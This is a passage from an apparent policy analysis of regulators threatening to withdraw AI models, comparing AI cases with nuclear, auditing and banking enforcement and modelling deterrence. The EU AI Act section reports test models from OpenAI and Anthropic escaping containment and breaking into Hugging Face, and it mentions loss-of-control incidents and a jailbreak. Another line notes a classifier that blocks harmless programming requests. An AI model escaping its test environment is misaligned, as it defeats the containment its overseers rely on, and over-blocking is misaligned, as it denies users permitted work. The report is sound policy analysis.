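DeepSeek's response to a later Italian case suggests that it may have cared about Italy. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, accused the company of failing to warn users properly that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek negotiated for months and submitted three sets of proposals. It agreed to show its warnings and terms in Italian, train its staff in Italian consumer law and try to make its models invent fewer facts. It would have 120 days to report on its progress, and the authority could reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

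DeepSeek seems to have wanted to keep its Italian users if it could do so cheaply. Translating a warning costs very little, but the Garante's complaints called into question whether DeepSeek could keep storing Europeans' data in China. A regulator predicting how a company will respond to a ban should therefore consider the cost of complying as well as the value of the market. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the South China Morning Post, in an article also carried by The Star, that DeepSeek could easily change its interface and terms but would find it harder to guarantee technical improvements.

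The competition authority also obtained commitments from the French developer Mistral and the company behind a chatbot called Nova AI, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). It imposed no fines and did not find that any of the three had broken the law. The authority opened a case against each company, so their changes don't show that action against one developer deters others, but it gave none of them reason to complain that a competitor had escaped action.

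### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to AP's *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (2026). People were using it on the social network X to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. Indonesia announced its restriction on 10 January (Ang, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*, 2026), and Malaysia followed the next day.

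Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator asked X for safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but the regulator complained that the company was relying on users to report bad images and had not dealt with the risks in the tool's design. It said that Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). xAI could therefore get the block lifted, but this condition was vaguer than the Garante's nine because the company had to work out for itself what would count as effective.

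xAI had adopted its first limit before either block, so it was responding to earlier complaints or, at most, to the prospect of a ban. BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content* (2026) reported that xAI restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers on 8 January. Fewer people could then make such pictures, and those who did were easier to identify, but subscribers could still make them.

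Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have internet providers block the service. Two days later X said it would stop Grok on its network from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such images where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia followed in early February.

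The second limit was a real change to the product and came within days of the blocks, but it is hard to say which regulator brought it about. Ofcom could threaten a large fine as well as a block, and officials in several other countries were also demanding action. Public outcry alone might have persuaded xAI, although its first response, charging for the feature, suggests that it hoped to do less. The rule on illegal images also shows that a company can combine a safety change with a partial exit by removing a feature only where the law forbids it.

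Indonesia, Malaysia and Ofcom all acted against Grok or X alone. They had reason to, since X let people request sexual images of real people in public replies and spread them on the same network. OpenAI and Google already prohibited such images when made without consent. If the blocks affected these two companies, they probably did so by prompting stricter enforcement of existing rules, which outsiders can't easily detect.

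### How the European Commission can restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, and the Act gives it four main powers:

1. *Request information (Article 91).* The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and answer questions by a deadline. It has to state its purpose and the possible fines.
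2. *Evaluate the model (Article 92).* If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, the Commission can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. *Request measures (Article 93).* The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also reaches copies that customers already have.
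4. *Impose a fine (Article 101).* The ceiling is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

The third power is called a request, but a developer can receive the fine for refusing one, withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying access for an evaluation. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that ceiling applies to practices the Act bans, such as some forms of social scoring.

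Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, much as Italy's competition authority did with DeepSeek. A cautious Commission would probably go through every stage, giving the developer several chances to change before losing any customers. But it does not have to, because the Act allows it to request a model's withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate", even if it has not evaluated the model first.

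This procedure suits a regulator that wants to change a developer's conduct, because the developer learns what is wrong and can propose its own remedy. It may be less useful in an emergency. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect on the day he sent it, while a developer in Europe could risk the fine and keep selling a model during a dispute.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

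The Commission first used these powers over the 2026 break-ins by models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, an official said on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. Both had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits signatories to reporting serious incidents. They may have reported early because they expected the Commission to enforce the rules, or simply because they had promised to report.

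In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, it acted on the advice of its scientific panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. At the panel's meeting on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The Commission may have begun with OpenAI and Anthropic because their incidents were the most serious, but it has not explained the choice. If it has similar evidence about the others and never questions them, the two companies will have grounds to complain of selective enforcement.

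Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore publicly used only the first of its four powers. US officials have not announced any product withdrawal over the same break-ins.

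The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this protects a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which he said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

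Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Only one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the company would also find it harder to claim the exemption for the other by arguing that it had not yet reached the market.

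OpenAI's break-in took place in July 2026, after developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025 but before the Commission's power to fine them began in August 2026. The companies may also argue, then, that the Commission can't punish them for something that happened before it had that power. The Commission could still ask them to make their test environments safer now.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could worsen the tension. OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from this political pressure without lobbying for it, although Anthropic can hardly count on the administration's help.

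Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would do no more to fix the developers' test environments than a US export order would, and a model that escaped from a test environment could still reach a server in Paris. Regulators could address the fault more directly by requesting stronger containment, backed by the fine, but this would work only while the companies wanted to keep selling in Europe.

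## Licence threats in nuclear power, auditing and banking

Most of the orders against AI companies were issued in 2023 or later, so it is too early to know how long their effects last. Officials have used similar threats against nuclear plants, accounting firms and banks for much longer. Three American cases from those industries involve problems that an AI regulator could also face: a failure at one firm that endangers other firms, a shortage of firms after one closes, and a company so large that officials fear the consequences of stopping it.

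### Peach Bottom and the nuclear industry's institute

On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later it gave the licence holder, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reported that control-room staff had at times slept or neglected the controls for at least five months, especially on the night shift. Managers had either condoned this or should have known about it. The company kept its licence but had to submit a detailed plan for obeying the rules before it could ask to restart either reactor.

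The NRC sent this notice to the owners of every other American reactor and recommended that they go through it with their operators. The owners therefore knew exactly what conduct had led to the shutdown, whereas other AI developers did not know this about the order against Anthropic.

The nuclear industry had been warning Philadelphia Electric for years. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants and report privately to the companies that ran them. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, which John Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded to the NRC. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating,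 and Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He also went to Philadelphia to raise his concerns in person.

Private pressure from peers had therefore failed for more than two years when the NRC acted. INPO also did not discover that operators were sleeping. Six engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to act on their complaints.

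INPO had more effect once the plant was shut. In its first recovery plan, Philadelphia Electric put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements would not last because head office had not changed. In a letter in January 1988, he called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at head office appeared to have been held to account. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, all of whom could put pressure on it.

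In April 1988 the company submitted a fuller plan, with new managers and stronger oversight from the top. It did so only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations", according to a later NRC assessment. The NRC also proposed a record fine of $1.25 million and, for the first time, fines on individual operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. The commissioners voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart.

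The shutdown changed the company's conduct, but slowly, even though the plant could produce no electricity in the meantime. Pate's letter may explain part of the delay. He thought the company was adding inspectors and committees because it believed the NRC wanted them, and that so many outside checks would weaken the responsibility of the managers in charge. A firm under threat may well choose the changes officials can most easily see. But Pate was probably too suspicious of outsiders, since the problem had come to light because of the General Electric engineers.

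Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain how the nuclear industry came to police itself. The title refers to plant owners' realisation after Three Mile Island that another serious accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also had a direct financial stake, because under the Price-Anderson Act the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute when the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The nuclear-power writer Jack Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led the owners to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

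A careless company could therefore cause the others to lose money, or even their plants, and the other companies gave INPO ways to put pressure on it. At an annual conference, INPO privately shows chief executives a ranking of companies from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO's ratings also affect insurance costs, and INPO can complain to a company's board and press for new executives or a shutdown, according to a presentation published by the Washington research institute CSIS. Some members resisted INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

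Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and frank private criticism, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties. Peach Bottom fits that account poorly, because its chief executive had received the criticism in person, yet the company did not make lasting changes until the NRC had closed the plant.

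Shared danger does not always lead an industry to police itself, either. When a chemical company had an accident, the share prices of similar companies fell too, so the industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. After that, an accident at one company lowered the others' share prices much less. But Andrew King's research, described in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, found that the programme did not make its members perform any better, which suggests that companies that mainly fear for their reputation can protect it without becoming safer.

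The NRC was not always willing to use its power. In autumn 2001 its inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they prepared an emergency shutdown order. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to an inspector general's report summarised in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The following February, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel vessel.

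AI developers are less affected by each other's safety failures than nuclear utilities are. Officials probably limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 partly because of the Fable 5 jailbreak, so one developer's fault can cost another money. But OpenAI could also win customers from Anthropic, whereas a utility in another state could not gain customers when Peach Bottom closed. AI developers do not have to pay for each other's accidents, and they have no institute that can send inspectors, bypass a chief executive to reach the board, or influence the price of insurance. Without powers like these, the industry body that Demis Hassabis proposed in summer 2026 could end up like Responsible Care.

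Without such an institute, complaints about a developer may go to the government very quickly. Amazon took the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary within days, while INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for three years before asking the company to give Pate's letter to the NRC. The delay let a dangerous plant keep running, but it also gave the company a chance to fix its problems before it lost anything.

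The effect on customers also matters. Philadelphia Electric had other power stations, including a second nuclear plant, so a two-year closure was easier for its customers to bear. Customers of a withdrawn AI model can often switch to a rival model, unless officials have stopped that one for the same fault.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

Prosecutors can put an accounting firm out of business by indicting it, even though they have no power over its licences. The Federalist Society wrote that if KPMG, one of the largest firms, were indicted, it would probably have its licences suspended by regulators, be disqualified from government contracts, and lose its clients and best staff. Clients can leave before a trial begins, because their auditor may soon lose the right to sign their accounts.

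Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. In March 2002 the US Justice Department indicted the firm for obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. Many clients had already left by the time a jury convicted it in June. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer, and thousands of its employees lost their jobs.

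The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing was left of the firm, so winning the appeal could not restore its business.

That same summer prosecutors had to decide what to do about KPMG, which had helped wealthy clients claim at least $11 billion in false tax losses and hidden the schemes from the tax authorities. The false losses cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement* noted that a guilty verdict would have barred the firm from working for public companies.

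Only four large accounting firms remained. They audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of all public-company sales, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). Losing KPMG would have left three. A multinational that already used those three for consulting or tax work might have had trouble finding a new auditor, because auditors have to be independent of the companies they audit.

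In August 2005 the Justice Department offered KPMG a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) reported that government lawyers wanted to avoid a repeat of the job losses at Andersen. *KPMG Partners Lucked Out*, a column carried by CorpWatch, argued that the government did not dare indict KPMG because the country would have had too few large accounting firms. Both reasons probably mattered, but Attorney General Alberto Gonzales publicly gave only the more sympathetic one, saying that the agreement protected "innocent workers and others from the consequences of a conviction".

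KPMG still agreed to pay $456 million, admitted wrongdoing and closed two parts of its tax practice, including the one that advised rich individuals, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). It agreed never to sell ready-made tax schemes again. A former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would monitor the firm for three years, and the tax authorities for two more. Prosecutors charged nine people, most of them former KPMG partners. A judge dismissed the charge against the firm after the deferral period ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

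Andersen's collapse seems to have frightened both prosecutors and KPMG. Both had seen that an indictment could harm people who had done nothing wrong, and KPMG could not be sure that prosecutors would hold back. KPMG was frightened enough to stop paying the legal fees of its accused employees, which it had normally paid. In *United States v. Stein*, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that the government had "threatened to indict, and thus to destroy" the firm, and that KPMG escaped by giving in. In 2008, the Second Circuit agreed in the same case that KPMG had acted under the government's "overwhelming influence", and it upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 people.

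The threat was therefore still credible enough to change KPMG's conduct in 2005, and prosecutors went too far in using it. Later firms had more reason to doubt the threat, because they had seen prosecutors decline to indict KPMG even though it admitted to a multibillion-dollar fraud. But they could not count on the same treatment, because having only three remaining rivals gave KPMG some protection that a firm in a more crowded industry would have lacked.

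A regulator that put a frontier AI developer out of business would face the same difficulty. The company's customers would move to the few developers that were left, and each of those would become harder to close. But AI regulators have a better option than prosecutors had in 2005, because an indictment can't be partial, whereas Commerce Secretary Lutnick could lift the controls on Anthropic in stages. Anthropic survived, so officials could carry out their threat and still be able to threaten the company again.

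Regulators should not rely on every developer surviving. A smaller company with one product, or one that urgently needs new investors, might fail during an order lasting only a few weeks. If a court later found the order unlawful, the ruling would come too late to save the company, as it did for Andersen in 2005. Such a mistake is more likely because the AI industry has no institute of experienced engineers from other companies to tell officials how serious a fault is before they act.

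### HSBC's American charter

Between 2006 and 2010, the American subsidiary of HSBC, a British bank, employed far too few people to watch for money laundering and gave Mexico its lowest risk rating. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. HSBC also handled about $660 million in payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan, and removed their names from payment messages so that American banks would not notice.

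HSBC's American subsidiary needed a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. If HSBC pleaded guilty or was convicted, the OCC would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. Prosecutors could therefore put the charter at risk, but the OCC would decide whether to revoke it.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from emails between Treasury officials. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee wrote the report, which the committee did not formally adopt. In early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended that HSBC plead guilty. On 10 September Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble, especially in Europe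 and Asia. On a call with other agencies the next day, the OCC said it could not rule out a hearing on the charter. British regulators on the call replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster".

The Justice Department said on that call that its leaders wanted to understand the consequences of a conviction before they decided. Two months later Attorney General Eric Holder met HSBC's executives and offered them a deferred prosecution agreement. Treasury officials understood the offer to be take-it-or-leave-it, with a deadline of 14 November, but HSBC was still sending back heavily edited drafts in December. The first draft would have cancelled an executive's whole bonus for failing to meet compliance standards. The final version covered only senior executives and said they "could" lose it.

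HSBC and the government announced the deal on 11 December 2012. The bank paid about $1.92 billion, admitted the facts and kept its charter.

The committee's staff concluded that Holder overruled the recommendation to prosecute because he feared the effect on the financial system. The emails make this likely but do not prove it, because they show only what Treasury officials heard about the decision. The Justice Department refused to hand over its own records. The staff also worked for Holder's political opponents, although they published many of the emails so that anyone could check them.

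Holder's statements support their conclusion better than some of the emails do. In March 2013 he told senators that some financial institutions had become so large that it was "difficult for us to prosecute them". Two months later he said that people had misunderstood him and that banks were "not too big to jail". The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) quotes him later arguing that his prosecutors would have brought cases against banks if they could have. That may be true of individual bankers, whose guilt is hard to prove, but it is less convincing about HSBC itself, which had admitted the facts.

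Loretta Lynch, whose Brooklyn office had handled the case, defended the settlement before she succeeded Holder, in written answers to senators published in *Nomination of Loretta E. Lynch to be Attorney General* (2015). She wrote that the effect on other people was only one of many factors, and that the OCC, not the Justice Department, decided whether a bank kept its charter. That was correct, but it left out that prosecutors, by not insisting on a guilty plea, had spared the Comptroller from having to decide whether to hold a hearing.

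Her stronger argument was that the settlement achieved more than a conviction would have. HSBC had to apply American anti-money-laundering standards worldwide, although American law required this only of its US business. It also had to pay for an independent monitor during the agreement's five years. Nearly all the senior executives who had overseen the failed controls were replaced, and HSBC took back bonuses from those responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme. Judge John Gleeson approved the agreement in July 2013 and wrote that it contained "much of what might have been accomplished by a criminal conviction", as Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported.

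These were real burdens, and the duty to follow American standards abroad probably did more against money laundering than a larger fine would have. But the effectiveness of the supervision is disputed. The campaign group Public Citizen wrote in *A Travesty of Justice* that HSBC had reportedly resisted reforms in the first year and had become involved in a currency-fraud case while the agreement was in force. The Justice Department still released the bank from the agreement after five years. Gleeson had intended to oversee the agreement himself, but an appeals court ruled in 2017 that judges have no authority to do so unless there are signs of impropriety, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017).

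American officials also seem to have done little to check the warnings about HSBC. Lynch knew of nobody in the Justice Department who had consulted an economist about the case. A Treasury official told senators that the Treasury had been unable to offer "any meaningful assessment" of how a criminal case might affect the financial system. Lynch recalled no substantive opinion from any regulator about the economic consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the British warning of a global disaster. The Comptroller might also have held a hearing and let HSBC keep its charter. Prosecutors may therefore have given up a guilty plea to avoid a charter loss that was unlikely anyway.

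An AI developer could be in a similar position if enough hospitals, banks and government offices came to depend on its models. The company and its customers would then have a strong incentive to predict disaster if officials threatened to withdraw the models, and some of those predictions could be right. Officials could judge the predictions better if they had already worked out which services would fail and how quickly each could switch to another developer. They could also exempt the most dependent users, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5. That would have been much harder with a bank, whose customers, lenders and trading partners all relied on the same charter.

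If officials decided to supervise a large AI developer instead of stopping it, they would have fewer standards and less expertise to draw on than HSBC's monitor had. That monitor could compare the bank's conduct with detailed money-laundering laws, and bank examiners already knew the business. A monitor at an AI company would have few agreed standards for a safe model and no equivalent of INPO to lend experienced inspectors from other developers. Engineers from those developers would know what to look for, but they would also see a competitor's secrets.

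## Theory: when a threat of withdrawal is believed

Officials hesitated to endanger HSBC's charter because many other people would have suffered if the bank had lost it. A firm may therefore think that the penalty it fears most is also the least likely. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens, starting with the firm's decision and then the regulator's.

### The firm's decision

A firm that cares only about money compares the price of safeguards with the loss it can expect if it goes without them. Let c be the cost of the safeguards, including any sales the firm gives up by releasing its product later. Let p be the chance that the regulator detects their absence, q the chance that the regulator then withdraws the licence, and L what the firm would lose. The firm complies when:

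c ≤ p × q × L

Suppose safeguards would cost Alder, the invented chatbot company, $40 million. The regulator has an even chance of noticing if they are missing (p = 0.5), and withdrawal would cost Alder $1 billion (L). Multiplying p by L gives $500 million, and $40 million is 8% of that, so Alder complies if it believes q is at least 0.08.

What counts is Alder's belief, which may be wrong. Anthropic may have put q close to zero before the order of June 2026.

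*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar test to Indian data-protection penalties. In its example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, while a company that is caught loses 3.5 billion rupees from penalties and damage to its reputation. The company should comply if the combined chance of a breach, detection and punishment exceeds 2.9%. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the penalty.

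In analysing licence withdrawal, it helps to separate detection from punishment, because either can fail without the other. More inspectors would raise the probability of detection, p, but not the probability that a detected violation is punished, q, if senior officials are afraid to act on what the inspectors find. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, inspectors had prepared a shutdown order, but their superiors held off issuing it.

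The inequality also implies that threats fail against a firm with too little to lose. If Alder were worth only $50 million, it could lose no more than that, so even certain withdrawal after detection would give it an expected loss of $25 million, less than the safeguards cost. Threats also fail when regulators demand a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, because the developer can only stall, leave the market or promise something else.

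A firm may also spend money to hide the fault. If q is 0.2, Alder's expected loss from skipping the safeguards is $100 million. If spending $10 million on concealment cut p from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to $20 million, and the total of $30 million would be less than the cost of complying. The regulator can discourage this by punishing concealment separately, as Cruise's regulators did.

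### Becker's case for rare, heavy penalties

The inequality is a version of an argument by the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Raising the chance or severity of punishment makes the offence less attractive.

A regulator may be able to save money by threatening larger penalties and inspecting less. A 40% chance of losing $100 million and a 4% chance of losing $1 billion both give an expected loss of $40 million, but the second requires far fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy is to impose the largest possible fine, but rarely. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could employ a few inspectors and threaten to withdraw a developer's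 licence entirely.

A fine, though, transfers money from the offender to the public, whereas most other punishments also hurt bystanders. Becker represented this difference with a coefficient, b, that converts the offender's loss into society's loss. It is about zero for fines and above one for prison. If Alder lost $1 billion, its customers and employees lost another $800 million and its rivals gained $300 million, society's net loss would be $1.5 billion and b would be 1.5.

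A punishment that does ten times the damage one-tenth as often does the same damage on average, so harm to bystanders alone does not defeat the argument for rare, heavy penalties. The harder problem is that Becker's society commits to its policy in advance, whereas a real regulator decides after the offence, when withdrawing the licence would still harm bystanders but could no longer prevent the violation. Alder knows this and will lower its estimate of q.

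The effect of a threat also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. Becker noted that experienced judges thought the certainty of punishment deterred people more than its severity, which in his framework means that offenders like taking risks. That might be true of a developer gambling on reaching the market first. A company about to sell shares to the public probably doesn't like taking risks, so even a small chance of losing its licence could make it comply.

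### The regulator's decision

A regulator that has found a fault will withdraw the licence only if:

harm prevented + reputation gained > cost to customers + cost to allies + cost to the regulator itself

"Reputation gained" means the extra compliance the regulator can expect later, from this firm and others, because it has shown that it carries out its threats. Emil Michael relied on such a gain in October 2026 when he cited the order against Anthropic as proof that export controls work.

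The June order also shows how such an order can harm allies and, in turn, the government that issued it. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source says that foreign customers will hesitate to commit to American AI if they think Washington can switch it off. The administration was meanwhile offering selected exporters faster licence reviews and help from US officials, under a programme to sell American AI abroad. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* warns Indian readers that decisions made elsewhere could affect their access to foreign models, and mentions plans to run models such as DeepSeek on Indian infrastructure.

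*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which the regulator also acts in its own interest. The regulator benefits when people use AI, for example through taxes on sales. It uses resources to regulate properly and more to punish, but earns a reward for catching an unsafe developer. If journalists expose a regulator that isn't regulating properly, users stay away and the regulator gets nothing, so scrutiny of regulators can give them a reason to enforce the rules.

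However, the punishment in that model works like a fine. After a diligent regulator catches an unsafe developer, people keep using the product and the regulator keeps benefiting from its use. Withdrawing the licence would end both, so such a regulator would be more reluctant to do it than the model implies.

The next table applies the regulator's condition to three invented firms, with amounts in millions of dollars. No firm knows how highly officials will value the harm prevented and the reputation gained, and each considers any value between zero and the maximum in the second row equally likely. So q is the share of that range above the total cost. For all three firms, the chance of detection is 0.5 and safeguards cost $40 million.

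| | Small firm | Medium firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's loss from withdrawal (L) | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Maximum benefit of withdrawal to the regulator | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost to customers | 30 | 350 | 3,800 |
| Cost to allies | 0 | 50 | 650 |
| Cost to the regulator itself | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Total cost of withdrawal to others | 40 | 500 | 4,950 |
| Chance of withdrawal after detection (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
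| Firm's expected loss (p × q × L) | 80 | 250 | 25 |

The large firm has the most to lose, but its expected loss is the smallest of the three, and it is the only one that would skip the safeguards. It would comply if q were just 0.016, but officials are so unlikely to act that q is even lower.

In this example, the benefit of stopping a dangerous product grows with the size of the firm, since a fault in a popular chatbot can hurt more people. Size weakens the threat only because the cost to others grows faster than this benefit. That assumption is plausible when rivals lack the computing capacity to take on all of a large firm's customers at once, but wrong if customers can easily switch.

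Interdependence can have the same effect even if the firm doesn't grow. If hospitals came to rely on the medium firm and had no substitute, the cost to customers might rise from $350 million to $800 million. Then q would fall to 0.05, the expected loss would again be $25 million, and the firm would stop paying for safeguards. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains that this could happen in finance because many firms rely on the same few models, so a failure in one model affects all of them at once. An official withdrawal would affect a bank that depends on the model in much the same way as a breakdown.

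Even a large developer can face withdrawal, as Anthropic did when officials stopped its two newest models. They may have thought the danger exceptional, or expected customers to manage for a short time with older models or competitors' products. The damage from a withdrawal also depends on how long it lasts. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A large firm may therefore do better to expect a short withdrawal than to assume it will face none.

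### When the quarrel is about something else

Political conflict can make officials more willing to act, because punishing an opponent may win them support and loses them fewer allies. This raises q, but a higher q does not necessarily make the firm more careful, because the firm will also consider how likely it is to lose its licence even if it installs the safeguards.

Call that chance s, and assume for simplicity that officials are equally likely to investigate Alder whether it is safe or not. Safeguards now protect Alder only from the difference between q and s, so it complies when:

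c ≤ p × (q − s) × L

With the earlier figures, Alder complies only if q exceeds s by at least 0.08. Suppose that before Alder quarrelled with the government, q was 0.10 and s was zero, so it complied. The quarrel adds a separate 30% chance that officials will find some reason to withdraw the licence once they investigate. Alder now faces a 30% chance of withdrawal if it is safe and a 37% chance if it is unsafe. The difference is 0.07, so the safeguards save Alder an expected $35 million but cost it $40 million. Alder therefore drops them, even though an unsafe Alder is nearly four times as likely to lose its licence as it was before the quarrel.

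The damage is greatest when the original threat was barely strong enough. If q had started at 0.30, the same quarrel would have left a difference of 0.21, and Alder would still have complied.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that courts reduce deterrence when they convict innocent people. Acquitting guilty people also reduces it, and standard theory treats the two errors as equally harmful to deterrence, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) observe. A licensing regulator would therefore weaken a favoured developer's incentive to be safe by sparing it when it is unsafe, just as it would weaken a disfavoured developer's incentive by punishing it when it is safe.

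Uncertainty about the standard can also make a firm too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people often take excessive precautions to reduce the risk that someone will wrongly find them at fault. Anthropic's classifier, which blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one, may be an example. Such a firm spends more on precautions, but it chooses the ones that will satisfy officials, which may not be the ones that reduce danger most.

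A quarrel could even improve safety if officials needed a genuine fault before they could act. The hostile regulator would be waiting for Alder to make a mistake, so q would rise while s stayed at zero. Fair hearings and independent courts therefore protect firms and also preserve the difference between q and s, which gives the firm a reason to pay for safeguards.

Some observers think the government's treatment of Anthropic failed this test. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported the company in court against the Pentagon's sanctions, argued that the sanctions were a message to companies to follow the government's wishes or face similar consequences. A developer that suspects the June export order was motivated by a grudge will likewise behave as if s were high, even if that suspicion is wrong.

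### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators should have a range of penalties and escalate through them. In one version of their enforcement pyramid, the regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm refuses to change, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the licence and finally revokes it. The regulator returns to persuasion when the firm cooperates. The pyramid narrows from persuasion at the base to revocation at the top because regulators should use the harsher methods less often.

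A regulator that starts gently spends less and avoids insulting managers who want to obey the law anyway. Escalation is important because a firm could otherwise save money by prolonging negotiations. The sanction at the top of the pyramid also works on a firm too reckless to respond to any incentive, since the regulator can stop its product whatever its managers think.

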